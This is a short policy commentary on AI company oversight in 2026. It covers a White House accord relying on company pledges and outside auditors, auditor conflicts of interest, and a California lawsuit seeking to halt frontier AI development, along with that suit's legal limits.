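The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on companies' own promises. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, after the companies will have chosen their auditors.

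Auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the company they check pays them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. An auditor of an AI company would need full access, a fee that didn't depend on pleasing the company, and the right to report problems to the government. METR's experience suggests that if auditors have access but don't control what is published, the public can't check their conclusions.

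On 12 November, nonprofit groups including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to halt frontier AI development rather than leave that decision to the companies (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

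California's broad unfair competition law allows courts to order a company to stop an unfair practice, but private plaintiffs must show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice. This requirement is hard to meet when the main harm lies in the future, though the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes qualify if it had to divert resources to respond. A judge may also hesitate to halt an entire technology under a general statute, and may leave the question to legislators. Even a complete victory would bind only the companies named in the suit, and foreign developers could continue.

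Using the companies' warnings against them in court would also lead lawyers to advise executives to say less, and the public would lose one of its few sources of information about what the companies fear. Legislators could prevent this by requiring every frontier developer to publish its risk estimates, so that no company would gain by keeping quiet.
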